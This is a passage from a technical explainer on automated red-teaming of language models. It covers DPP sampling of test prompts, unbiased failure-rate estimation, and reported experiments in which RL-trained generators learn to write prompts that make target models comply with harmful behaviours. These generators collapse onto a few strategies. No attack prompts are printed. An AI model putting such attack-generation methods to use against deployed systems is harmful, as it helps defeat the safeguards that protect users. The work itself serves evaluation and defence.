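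### What the computation costs

The table gives rough operation counts, without constant factors, for N = 10,000 prompts, k = 100 places and embeddings with d = 1,000 dimensions.

| Step | Growth | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Eigendecomposition of L | N³ | 10^12 |
| Eigendecomposition through the dual matrix | Nd² | 10^10 |
| Recurrence for e_k | Nk | 10^6 |
| Picking prompts, naive version | Nk³ | 10^10 |
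| Picking prompts, improved version | Nk² | 10^8 |

A current computer can easily handle a trillion operations, and the kernel takes up 800 megabytes at standard precision. The team needs to decompose the kernel only once, however many samples it draws. The cubic growth becomes a problem for larger pools. A kernel for the 36,864 prompts from one of Tava's training runs would take up about 11 gigabytes, and decomposing it would take about 50 times as much computation.

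The dual matrix avoids most of this computation when the kernel consists of dot products. Let B be the N by d matrix whose row i is prompt i's embedding multiplied by its quality score. Then L = BBᵀ, and the d by d matrix C = BᵀB has the same nonzero eigenvalues as L. If w is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then Bw/√λ is the corresponding eigenvector of L. The program can therefore sample exactly without building L. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) and *Determinantal Point Processes in Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) both give a running time proportional to Nd². A Gaussian kernel usually has full rank, so this shortcut doesn't apply to it.

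The improved version of the picking stage comes from *Optimized Algorithms to Sample Determinantal Point Processes* (2018), which describes it as simple to program and makes "no great claim to novelty". *Determinantal Point Processes in Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* describes an even faster version, which proposes prompts at random and rejects some of them. Once each prompt's starting total is known, its running time grows only as k³ log k.

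### Exact samplers for very large pools

Exact sampling is possible without computing eigenvectors. The method in *Exact Sampling of Determinantal Point Processes without Eigendecomposition* (2018) first selects a larger set by independent choices, with probabilities high enough that the set contains a DPP sample, and then thins it one item at a time. But its preparation time still grows as N³, according to a comparison in *Exact sampling of determinantal point processes with sublinear time preprocessing* (Dereziński, Calandriello and Valko, 2019).

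Their method, DPP-VFX, was the first exact sampler for general kernels to avoid that growth. It first builds a rough approximation of the kernel from a small number of its columns and uses it to estimate every prompt's inclusion probability. Using these estimates, it draws an intermediate sample of roughly k² prompts. It then accepts or rejects this sample at random, with an acceptance probability that exactly cancels the errors in the approximation. Once a sample is accepted, an ordinary exact sampler draws the final selection from it. A poor approximation causes more rejections and slows sampling, but the distribution of the output stays correct.

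Dereziński and colleagues tested DPP-VFX on images of handwritten digits, using a machine with 24 processor cores. The eigenvector method couldn't handle more than 15,000 images. DPP-VFX drew its first sample from a million images in 68 seconds, after about nine rejections on average. In these tests they controlled only the sample's expected size. To get exactly k items, they rescale the kernel and discard draws of the wrong size. They prove that, with the right scale, each draw has k items with probability at least a constant divided by √k.

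DPP-VFX still has to estimate an inclusion probability for every item. *Sampling from a k-DPP without looking at all items* (Calandriello, Dereziński and Valko, 2020) removed that requirement. Its sampler, α-DPP, takes a uniform random portion of the pool, large enough to be varied, and does all the heavy computation on that portion. A rejection test again makes the result exact for the whole pool. Simply running a k-DPP on a random portion gives no such guarantee. With k = 10 and a million images, α-DPP read as little as 1% of them, and its running time stayed roughly constant as the pool grew.

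These results don't carry over to filling 100 places from 10,000 prompts. The portion of the pool that α-DPP has to read is at most about k² divided by the kernel's effective dimension, which is the expected sample size of the ordinary DPP. In the million-image test, k² was only 100 and the effective dimension was about 1,000. With k = 100, k² is 10,000, and the effective dimension can't exceed the pool size of 10,000, so the bound doesn't guarantee any saving. The bound on running time also contains a term of k⁹√k, which is 10^19 operations here, compared with 10^12 for the eigendecomposition. Calandriello and colleagues say their analysis may be too conservative, and practical running times are much shorter than the bounds suggest. Even so, the eigenvector method is the better choice for 10,000 prompts, using the dual matrix if the kernel allows it. The newer samplers make sense for choosing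 ten or twenty prompts from a pool of hundreds of thousands.

### Markov chains and rounding errors

A Markov chain sampler starts with any set of k prompts and repeatedly proposes swapping one of them for a prompt outside the set, accepting or rejecting each swap according to how the determinant would change. After enough swaps, the set is approximately a k-DPP sample. The method needs no eigenvectors and little memory. However, Calandriello and colleagues note that the guarantee applies only once the chain has run long enough for the effect of the starting set to fade, which is hard to verify. Dereziński and colleagues ran their chains for N × k steps, the theoretically recommended minimum, which would be a million steps here. On the largest pool for which they report times for both methods, the chain took 358 seconds and DPP-VFX took 38 seconds. Each further independent sample requires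 another full run of the chain.

An exact algorithm can still give inexact results because of the computer's limited arithmetic, since elementary symmetric polynomials can range over dozens of orders of magnitude. When Barthelmé and colleagues ran the standard summation on the eigenvalues 1, 2, …, 200, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent at about k = 130. On a rapidly shrinking sequence, they became too small. Storing logarithms avoids both problems. Dividing the kernel by a constant, which leaves a k-DPP unchanged, also avoids them in many cases.

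Rounding can also hide a violation of the rank limit. If the kernel's rank is below k, then e_k is zero and the k-DPP doesn't exist. But numerical libraries often return tiny positive numbers for eigenvalues that should be zero, and a program that doesn't check for this will treat them as nonzero and return k prompts anyway. Barthelmé and colleagues warn that in practice the effective rank has to be "quite a bit larger than k", or the numerical difficulties become overwhelming. The effective rank may be too low, most obviously when the pool consists of near-copies.

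A small kernel makes any implementation easy to check. In 10,000 draws of two prompts from the three in the example, the paraphrases should appear together about 483 times, with a standard deviation of 21, so a count of 300 or 700 would indicate a mistake.

### Inclusion probabilities

The main practical benefit of exact sampling is that a team can calculate each prompt's chance of selection. For a k-DPP, Barthelmé and colleagues multiply a prompt's share of each eigenvector by the chance that the sampler keeps that eigenvector, and add up the results. In the example, the sampler keeps the three eigenvectors with probabilities 0.977, 0.950 and 0.073. Prompt 1's inclusion probability is therefore

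0.465 × 0.977 + 0.035 × 0.950 + 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.524.

Prompt 2 has the same probability, and prompt 3 has 0.952. The three add up to 2, the number of places.

A faster approximation rescales the kernel so that an ordinary DPP selects k items on average, and uses that DPP's inclusion probabilities instead. It is crude for three prompts, giving 0.574, 0.574 and 0.852. Barthelmé and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the difference vanishes as the pool grows. In one of their tests, the approximation was practically exact for 100 items or more.

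We can also calculate the chance that a sample includes at least one prompt from a given group. Loonis and Mary (2015), in *Determinantal sampling designs*, note that the items an ordinary DPP leaves out also form a DPP, whose marginal kernel is I − K. The chance of missing every prompt in a group is therefore the determinant of the group's part of I − K. For the two paraphrases that chance is 32.7%, so an ordinary DPP selects at least one of them 67.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for independent selection with the same inclusion probabilities. Loonis (2025), in *Two-stage indirect determinantal sampling designs*, used this kind of calculation to plan samples for a network of face-to-face surveyors. A red team could use it to find the chance that each risk category gets at least one test. For a k-DPP, the team could instead estimate that chance by drawing a few thousand samples and counting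 how many include the category.

### An unbiased failure rate from an uneven sample

A DPP sample over-represents unusual prompts, so the share of failures in the sample is a biased estimate of the share in the pool. Suppose prompts 1 and 2, the two paraphrases, cause the target model to fail and prompt 3 doesn't. The pool's true failure rate is 0.667. A sample of prompts 1 and 2 has a failure rate of 1, and a sample that pairs either of them with prompt 3 has a rate of 0.5. The average over many samples is 0.524.

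Dividing each result by its prompt's inclusion probability removes the bias. The estimate is

(1/N) × (sum of y_i/π_i over the sampled prompts),

where y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the inclusion probability. Statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Loonis and Mary note that no other set of fixed weights is unbiased for every possible pattern of results. A mixed pair now gives an estimate of 0.636 and the pair of paraphrases gives 1.272. Weighted by how often each kind of pair occurs, these average exactly 0.667.

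An unbiased estimator can still give an impossible failure rate, such as the 127% here, because unbiasedness describes the average over many samples. Dividing by the sum of the weights 1/π_i instead of by N keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, but it introduces a small bias, and the average here becomes 0.662.

The weighted estimate's precision depends on whether similar prompts behave alike. The table compares the estimate's standard deviation with that of the ordinary average over two prompts chosen uniformly at random.

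| Prompts that cause failures | True rate | Standard deviation, weighted k-DPP | Standard deviation, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| 3 only | 0.333 | 0.075 | 0.236 |
| 1 only | 0.333 | 0.318 | 0.236 |

The k-DPP usually selects only one of the two paraphrases. When both give the same result, this avoids a largely redundant test. When only one causes a failure, the k-DPP is less precise than random selection, because the result for the selected prompt is usually counted for both. Loonis and Mary give an exact variance formula for ordinary DPPs that contains the same trade-off, and they expect repulsion to keep the variance small in general. For red teaming, that expectation depends on the embedding placing prompts close together only when the target responds to them similarly.

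A lopsided pool makes the problem worse. Suppose the 9,900 variants of one idea in such a pool together receive ten of the 100 places in the sample. Each variant has an inclusion probability of about 0.1%, so each one tested stands for 990 prompts. If the variants succeed about half the time, more or less at random, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is around 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a uniform random sample of 100. The weights therefore suit a team that chose a varied set for other reasons and wants to estimate a failure rate from the same tests.

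The weights also correct for quality scores, which would otherwise inflate the estimated failure rate by favouring prompts that seem likely to cause failures. But they can't correct for a quality score of zero, because a prompt with that score is never drawn and contributes nothing to the estimate, however often it causes failures.

If the judge has already scored the whole pool, the team knows the judged failure rate without any sampling. The team can then use the sample to measure the judge's errors. Human reviewers read the 100 selected answers. The team uses the weights to estimate the average difference between the reviewers' verdicts and the judge's, then adds that difference to the judged rate. Suppose the judge called all three prompts failures and reviewers would confirm only prompts 1 and 2. The corrected estimate is still 0.667 on average, and its standard deviation falls from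 0.136 to 0.075.

These guarantees don't hold for a selection that only resembles a DPP sample. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* notes that the developers of an earlier recommender system describe it as sampling from a DPP, but that it builds its set by a deterministic greedy method, adding one item at a time. Selecting prompts this way gives each one an inclusion probability of 0 or 1, and no weights can recover the failure rate of the prompts with probability 0. Anyone judging a report of "DPP selection" should ask whether the team drew a random sample and can supply the inclusion probabilities.

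### Limits of the guarantee

An exact sample follows the distribution that the kernel defines on the pool, so mistakes in the embedding can affect which prompts are drawn. The sample also may not be the most varied set available, and a team that draws only once may get two paraphrases of the same prompt.

The weighted failure rate is likewise an estimate for the pool, and a prompt that the generator never wrote has no inclusion probability. Suppose the target model in the example would also fail on a fourth kind of prompt that is absent from the pool. The estimate would still average 0.667, and drawing more samples from the same pool would never reveal that failure.

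## How prompt generators lose variety

A kind of prompt can be missing from the pool because another kind worked first. Teams often train generators with reinforcement learning, which gives each output a reward and makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those with the highest rewards. If the reward is 1 when the target model fails and 0 otherwise, the hundredth successful paraphrase of a prompt gets the same reward as the first successful prompt of a new kind. The paraphrase is also more likely to succeed, because a very similar prompt already has.

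### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose a generator starts by writing two kinds of prompt equally often, and one kind succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. Suppose also that each round of training scales each kind's share in proportion to its success rate. The ratio between the shares then grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after 24 rounds the first kind makes up 98.8% of the output, even though the second kind would still succeed half the time.

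A generator can lose variety even when every kind of prompt succeeds equally often on average. If one kind happens to do better in one batch, its share grows, and a reward for success alone doesn't correct the shift.

Both of Tava's studies train the generator with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator writes a group of prompts for the same harmful behaviour, and each prompt's reward is compared with the group's average:

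advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 prompts in a group of 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If three of the four successes are paraphrases of one another, the idea they share receives three times as much reinforcement as the other one, because each success has the same advantage. If all 16 prompts succeed, every advantage is zero, so a generator that has settled on one reliable idea gets no signal that would bring back the others. *PRISM* (2026), which studies the diversity of language models more generally, makes the similar point that once a model's attempts collapse, the rewards come from repeated variants of one solution and improvement stalls.

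Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty, and this does protect some variety. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the best possible policy under such a penalty:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where p₀(x) is the original model's probability of writing prompt x, r(x) is the prompt's expected reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Prompts that succeed equally often keep their original proportions. But a prompt whose success rate is ten percentage points higher gains a factor of exp(0.1/β). With β = 0.1 that factor is 2.7, and with β = 0.005, the value in both of Tava's studies, it is nearly 500 million. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and GRPO rescales the rewards, so the formula is only a rough guide. It does show that a weak penalty offers little protection against even a modest difference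 in success.

### Varied wording within one category

This problem appeared early in automated red teaming. According to Yun and colleagues, Perez and colleagues described the loop of generator, target and classifier in 2022, and some versions used reinforcement learning. In 2024, Hong and colleagues added a reward for novelty to counter mode collapse.

Yun and colleagues compared several such methods using a small generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The six example prompts they print for the simplest method, which rewards only success, use just two nearly identical wordings. The novelty reward and a method designed to sample from many modes at once produced more varied wording, but every example printed for either method falls into a single category of harm. Their own method reached 6 of 11 categories. They note that the older methods' prompts were fairly far apart by cosine distance,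 the usual measure, even though the prompts concentrated on a few categories.

A cross-test is more informative than printed examples, which are weak evidence because somebody chose them. The researchers trained four target models to refuse prompts from the older many-modes method, then tried prompts from their own method. On average, 28% of those prompts still succeeded. When the researchers swapped the two methods, only 0.2% did. The many-modes generator had evidently missed many failures that another generator could find.

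### Unpredictable words, familiar ideas

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to co-train a generator that learns to attack and a target that learns to refuse. The generators became effective but tended to settle on a narrow set of framings. This happened with a KL weight of 0.1, twenty times Tava's.

The researchers tried two remedies that act on token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the generator's next word is. One adds an entropy bonus to the training objective, and the other rebalances each update to keep entropy roughly constant. They trained three generators for 200 steps each against a fixed target, then had each write eight prompts per test objective.

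| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Mean cosine distance between prompts for one objective | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus raised token entropy by 57% but the distance between prompts by only 13%, and it lowered success by about ten points. The researchers read the prompts and found that the bonus had mostly varied the surface details of one underlying approach. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. The researchers conclude that the reward itself drives the collapse in strategies, and that a remedy probably has to measure how varied the strategies are.

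All three generators in the table had already been trained, so the figures don't show how much variety training removed. Finding that out requires measuring the same generator before and after training.

### Three runs measured from start to finish

Tava tried to reproduce the finding and measure its size. It used two openly available models, with Qwen2.5-14B as the generator and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the target. Each of the three runs had 24 rounds. In each round, the generator wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviours, received a reward for success alone, and was updated. After every second round, the target was trained to refuse the prompts that had succeeded.

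After each update, the generator also wrote eight prompts for each of 26 other behaviours not used in training. Tava computed the average cosine distance between prompts for the same behaviour and divided it by the same figure for the untrained generator. A ratio of 1 means the generator has kept all its original spread. The spread counted as reduced only if the ratio and its whole 95% interval fell below 0.75, a threshold set in advance, while the generator remained effective.

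| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread retained at the final check (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| Near-copies, untrained → update 24 | 4.5% → 21.2% | 3.0% → 19.2% | 0% → 13.0% |
| Behaviours whose first prompt succeeded, untrained → final check | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Largest strategy family's share of successes at update 24 | 79% | 63% | 32% |

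The near-copy figures use the 0.95 cutoff within each behaviour. The average similarity between prompts for the same behaviour rose from about 0.77 to 0.86, which lowered the determinant of a typical pair from 0.40 to 0.26.

The decline was uneven. In two runs the spread rose at first, reaching 1.41 times its original value after one update in run 1 and 1.66 times after two updates in run 2. The spread in run 1 later fell to 0.66 times its original value, recovered to 0.83 within two updates, and fell again. None of the checks a third and two thirds of the way through met the criterion. A team that measured its generator only once, early in training, might have concluded that training was making the prompts more varied.

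Tava decided when to stop after update 22, having seen some of the results. Budget was a consideration, but the intervals in all three runs already lay below 0.75. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. The final check used newly drawn prompts, but 47% to 74% of them were identical to prompts from the preceding measurement, so it added little independent evidence.

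Spread fell from 1 to about 0.62 in all three runs, which is too large a drop for the stopping decision to explain. The claim that each run lost at least a quarter of its spread is less certain, because the upper ends of the intervals were only 0.05 to 0.07 below the 0.75 threshold. The intervals also account only for the choice of the 26 behaviours, and some of the decline comes from prompts getting longer, which affects embedding distances.

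### Narrowing against a frozen target

The target may be causing the narrowing. As it learns to refuse more kinds of prompt, fewer kinds still work, and the generator has to concentrate on those. Tava tested this in the second study with three new runs that shared a random seed. The target learned as before in one run and stayed frozen in another. In the third, the target learned but the generator's learning rate was halved.

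| | Learning target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread retained at update 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Spread retained at update 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| 95% interval at update 24 | 0.493–0.610 | 0.465–0.578 | 0.631–0.782 |
| Prompts with the most common four-word opening, rounds 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Success with that opening / without it, rounds 19–24 | 62% / 52% | 60% / 47% | 33% / 23% |

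The generator facing a frozen target narrowed sooner, falling below 0.75 at update 10, while the one facing a learning target did so at update 16. By update 24 the two had about the same spread. A generator can therefore narrow without a learning target, and in this experiment the learning target seems to have delayed the narrowing.

Halving the learning rate also delayed both narrowing and success. At update 12, the slower generator had kept nearly all its spread, but only 16% of its prompts succeeded, compared with 50% for the generator trained at the full rate against a learning target. When Tava compared these two generators at success rates between 40% and 60%, the slower one had less spread. Slower training therefore doesn't prevent narrowing if the team trains for longer to reach the same success rate.

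The last two rows of the table resemble the example of the two kinds of prompt. In the first two runs, prompts without the common opening still succeeded about half the time, but they had shrunk to a fifth of the output or less. The measured advantages show how this happened in the run with a learning target. In rounds 9 to 14, prompts with the common opening had positive advantages on average. From round 17, their average was close to zero because they made up most of each group and so set its mean. The other prompts then had clearly negative advantages.

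Other measurements also suggest that the reward caused the narrowing. Successful prompts clustered together throughout the three new runs, as they already had at the first update of the earlier runs. A new prompt was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded, and this advantage was about the same whether or not the target was learning. Tava also found that the cap on the number of prompts used in each update had not distorted the mix. A few unusually large updates may have made some runs narrow sooner, but the generator with the halved learning rate narrowed without any such updates.

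Prompts for different behaviours also became more alike. Their average distance fell from 0.232 to 0.136 with the learning target and to 0.124 with the frozen one. A pool can therefore cover many harmful behaviours and still consist largely of one template applied to each.

The evidence is limited. Each condition had only one run, and the runs with learning and frozen targets already differed by 0.16 in retained spread after two updates, when their settings were still identical. Only the analysis of the first 12 updates was planned in advance. A single judge decided what counted as success, so the favoured prompts may partly reflect that judge's errors. The spread was also measured with only one embedding model.

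The study also did not show directly that rewarding a prompt made similar prompts more likely. That would require measuring the probability of fixed prompts before and after an update, or changing the reward and seeing whether the narrowing stops. In the earlier runs, a strategy family's success in one round was only weakly correlated with its growth in the next (−0.01 to 0.15). The reward is still the best-supported explanation for the narrowing, but its causal role is inferred.

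### Repetition in ordinary chat models

A team can avoid this kind of training by asking an ordinary chat model for test prompts. Chat models also repeat themselves, although most of the evidence comes from harmless requests.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking each for ten independent answers to every open-ended request in a set. A classifier trained on human judgements grouped answers together when one would offer a user nothing new over another. The average number of distinct answers out of ten ranged from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested. GPT-4o averaged 2.88.

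Larger models in a family were often less varied. The three sizes of Gemma 2, from smallest to largest, gave 5.66, 3.25 and 3.03 distinct answers. But some of the extra variety wasn't useful. Llama 3.2 1B scored lower than the larger Llama 3.1 8B on a combined measure of novelty and quality. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the classifier agreed with human labels only 79% of the time, so the exact counts matter less than the general pattern.

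In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found repetition both within and between models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. If the same holds for test prompts, pooling the output of several generators will add less variety than their number suggests.

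*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzes this evidence and weakens part of it. Answers to the same question share a topic and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even when their ideas differ. The re-analysis found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers would suggest.

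For the same reason, the average similarity of 0.77 between the untrained generator's test prompts in Tava's first study can't by itself show that they repeated the same ideas. The rise from 0.77 to 0.86 is more informative, because the behaviours and the embedding model stayed the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The answers also included many rarer comparisons, but much of this variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors at once. Among the 617 answers that offered just one metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.86, meaning they were about as varied as if they had used 1.86 equally common ideas.

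Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be, and the river is a very old human metaphor. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, eight of the researchers answered one set of requests themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Eight colleagues at one university are a small and similar group, so the comparison probably understates human variety.

One proposed cause is the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in which the people whose ratings guide this training systematically prefer familiar text, so the model learns to produce it. A generator rewarded for success is affected similarly, but its reward depends on a judge's verdict instead of raters' approval. *PRISM* adds that the training data, the learned weights and the method of sampling words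 can all reduce diversity, so making the sampling more random may not restore it.

The guide also describes Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities and then samples from that list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, and both methods' instructions placed in the user's prompt, GPT-4o reached 87.2% coverage with Verbalized Sampling and 92.8% with the plain request. For Llama 8B, the figures were 93.8% and 92.4%. Either way, a model may still be able to produce answers it rarely gives unprompted.

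Tava's second study includes a small direct check on attack prompts. In the run with a frozen target, the most common four-word opening appeared in 26% of first-round prompts, before any update. Prompting alone therefore produced some concentration, and training raised the share to between 80% and 92%.

### Narrowed pools and collapsed pools

These results range from partial narrowing to almost total collapse. Tava's generators in the first study kept more than 60% of their original spread, and most of their prompts for a given behaviour weren't near-copies. At the end of the third run, successes were spread over four strategy families, each with at least 17% of the total. By contrast, the success-only generator whose examples Yun and colleagues printed seems to have written nearly the same sentence over and over.

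A selector can still be useful when the pool has narrowed. In the late rounds with a frozen target, between 8% and 20% of the valid prompts lacked the common opening. In a pool of 10,000, that would leave 800 to 2,000 candidates for 100 places, although some might use the same template with a different opening.

Because most of the narrowing came late, a pool of prompts the team gathers throughout training should be more varied than one of the same size from the final rounds. However, a smaller share of its prompts will succeed. In Tava's first study, about 4% of prompts succeeded in the first three rounds and about 40% in the last three.

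## What the sampler does with a pool of near-copies

A pool from a narrowed generator usually still contains some unusual prompts. The number a k-DPP selects depends on how rare they are and how much the near-copies differ from one another. As an example small enough to work out exactly, suppose a pool holds 1,000 prompts in four modes of 980, 10, 5 and 5. All prompts have equal quality, and prompts from different modes have a similarity of 0.

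### Four modes of exact copies

Suppose first that the prompts within each mode are exact copies. A set's determinant is then 1 if all its prompts come from different modes and 0 if any two share a mode. The k-DPP therefore picks at most one prompt from each mode. The chance of a particular combination of modes is proportional to the product of their sizes, which is the number of ways to choose one prompt from each.

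For k = 2, the largest mode can pair with the mode of 10 in 9,800 ways and with each of the two modes of 5 in 4,900 ways, which gives 19,600 pairs. Another 125 pairs don't include the largest mode. All 19,725 pairs are equally likely, so the largest mode appears in 99.4% of selections. The same counting gives the rest of the table.

| Places | Mode of 980 | Mode of 10 | Each mode of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
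| k = 1 | 98% | 1% | 0.5% |
| k = 2 | 99.4% | 50.2% | 25.2% |
| k = 3 | 99.8% | 80.0% | 60.1% |
| k = 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| k = 5 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

A random pair would include a prompt from the mode of 10 only 2% of the time, so the k-DPP does far better than random selection. But the sizes of the modes still matter until the sample is large enough to include every mode.

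At k = 4, the k-DPP picks one prompt from each mode, and every prompt within a mode is equally likely to be picked. This is stratified sampling, a standard survey method. *A Faster Sampler for Discrete Determinantal Point Processes* (Barthelmé, Tremblay and Amblard, 2022) describes it as a special case of a DPP. A prompt in the largest mode has a 1 in 980 chance of being picked, and a prompt in either of the two smallest modes has a 1 in 5 chance.

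The kernel has rank 4, so at k = 5 every determinant is zero and the k-DPP doesn't exist. This happened in an experiment in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* that selected three database queries from each pool of 200. For one version of the kernel, the determinants summed to zero in 461 of 10,000 combinations of question and pool, and the researchers left that version out.

### Copies that differ slightly

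Generated prompts are more often paraphrases than exact copies. Suppose that two prompts in the same mode have a similarity of 1 − ε, and that each prompt's small variation points in its own direction, at right angles to all the others. If a set contains a prompts from one mode, that mode contributes a factor of

ε^(a−1) × (a − (a − 1)ε)

to the determinant. At a similarity of 0.95 the factor is 0.0975 for two prompts and 0.00725 for three, as before, and 0.00048 for four.

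There are 980 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 245,000 sets with one prompt from each mode, and each still has a determinant of 1. The chance that a sample of four covers all four modes is therefore 245,000/e₄, where e₄ is the sum of the determinants of all sets of four. e₄ can be computed from the eigenvalues. A mode of m prompts has one eigenvalue of m − (m − 1)ε and m − 1 eigenvalues of ε. At a similarity of 0.999, e₄ is about 376,000, and at 0.95 it is about 47.5 million.

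| Content of the sample | Similarity 0.999 | Similarity 0.99 | Similarity 0.95 | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt from each mode | 65.2% | 9.6% | 0.5% | 0.0006% |
| Two from the largest, two from different small modes | 31.9% | 46.8% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| Three from the largest, one from another | 2.5% | 36.6% | 47.7% | 7.6% |
| Four from the largest | 0.04% | 5.9% | 38.7% | 92.2% |
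| Anything else | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Average number of modes covered | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

At a similarity of 0.95, the k-DPP covers all four modes in only 0.5% of samples, though this is about 870 times as often as random selection does. More than a third of its samples consist of four variants of the same idea.

This is a strange result for a method meant to avoid similar items. Tava counted two prompts as near-duplicates when their similarity was above 0.95.

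### Why the near-copies win

The sampler draws sets with a near-copy pair more often because there are many more of them. At a similarity of 0.95, a given set with two prompts from the largest mode and one from each of two small modes is about a tenth as likely as a given set that covers all four modes. But there are about 60 million sets of the first kind and only 245,000 of the second, which is 245 times as many, so the sampler is about 24 times as likely to draw a set of the first kind.

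Sets with three prompts from the largest mode are each 138 times less likely than a set that covers all four modes, but there are 3.1 billion of them. At a similarity of 0.999, the penalties outweigh the number of sets with near-copies, because a near-copy pair reduces the determinant by a factor of 500, about twice the ratio of 245 to 1.

The eigenvalues show the same thing. At a similarity of 0.95, the three rare modes have eigenvalues of 9.55, 4.8 and 4.8, totaling about 19. The 996 eigenvectors that describe differences between near-copies have eigenvalues of only 0.05 each, but total about 50. The sampler nearly always keeps the eigenvector for the largest mode, so the rare modes compete with these differences for the other three places. At 0.999, the eigenvalues for the differences total only 1, and the rare modes usually fill those places.

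Generating more prompts in the same proportions doesn't help. With ten times as many prompts in every mode, the number of sets of each kind grows by a factor of about 10,000, so the chance of covering all four modes at 0.95 stays at about 0.5%.

None of this comes from an error in the sampling, so using a better sampler or checking that the existing one is exact would not change the table.

### The fifth place

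When the near-copies are extremely similar, the k-DPP with k = 4 almost always picks one prompt from each of the four modes. At a similarity of 0.9999, it does so 95% of the time. With k = 5, the sample has to repeat a mode, and it nearly always repeats the largest.

As ε approaches zero, the sampler almost always picks a set of five that covers every mode and repeats one, because any other set of five has a determinant smaller by at least another factor of ε. These sets all have the same determinant, about 2ε, so the sampler is equally likely to pick any of them. The number of sets that repeat a mode of m prompts is proportional to m − 1. The probability that the largest mode is the repeated one is therefore 979/(979 + 9 + 4 + 4), or 98.3%.

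*Extended L-ensembles* (Tremblay, Barthelmé and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theorem that covers this case. It applies to kernels that combine a few important features with a second kernel whose weight shrinks to zero. If k is no larger than the number of important features, only those features matter in the limit. If k is larger, the sample must use all of them, and the second kernel determines how the process fills the remaining places. Here the four modes are the important features, and the second kernel treats all the small variations alike.

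After the first four places, the k-DPP selects almost at random. With k = 100 and ε close to zero, the sample contains on average 95.4 prompts from the largest mode, 1.9 from the mode of 10 and 1.4 from each mode of 5. Random selection would give 98, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The k-DPP guarantees at least one prompt from each rare mode, which is valuable, but the team still uses about 95 of its 100 careful tests on one idea.

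### A hundred places in a lopsided pool

The k-DPP has more chances to reach a rare mode when it selects more prompts. At a similarity of 0.95, a selection of 100 prompts covers all four modes about 87% of the time, compared with 11% for random selection. About 96 of the 100 prompts still come from the largest mode. The k-DPP figures here and in the rest of this subsection use an approximation that rescales the kernel so that an ordinary DPP selects 100 prompts on average.

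The same approach applies to the lopsided pool of 10,000 described earlier, in which 9,900 prompts are variants of one idea and the other 100 are all different. If those 100 are unrelated to one another and to the variants, the number of them that a sample of 100 includes depends on how similar the variants are to one another.

| Similarity between variants | Different prompts recovered, out of 100 |
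|---|---|
| 0.999 | 73 |
| 0.99 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| Random selection | 1 |

A simple formula gives nearly the same answers. If n near-copies with similarity 1 − ε take up j places in the sample, a rare mode of m prompts has roughly a chance of

m / (m + nε/j)

of appearing. At 0.95 the variants take about 84 places, so nε/j is about 5.9, and a single unusual prompt has a chance of about 1/6.9, or 15%. Five prompts on the same unusual idea would have a chance of 46%. The formula explains why a modest amount of variation among the near-copies does so much damage. What matters is ε multiplied by the number of near-copies, and in a collapsed pool that number is very large.

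### When the largest mode also scores best

The examples so far give every prompt the same quality score. In a pool from a trained generator, the largest mode will often also have the highest scores, because training makes the generator produce more of the prompts that succeed.

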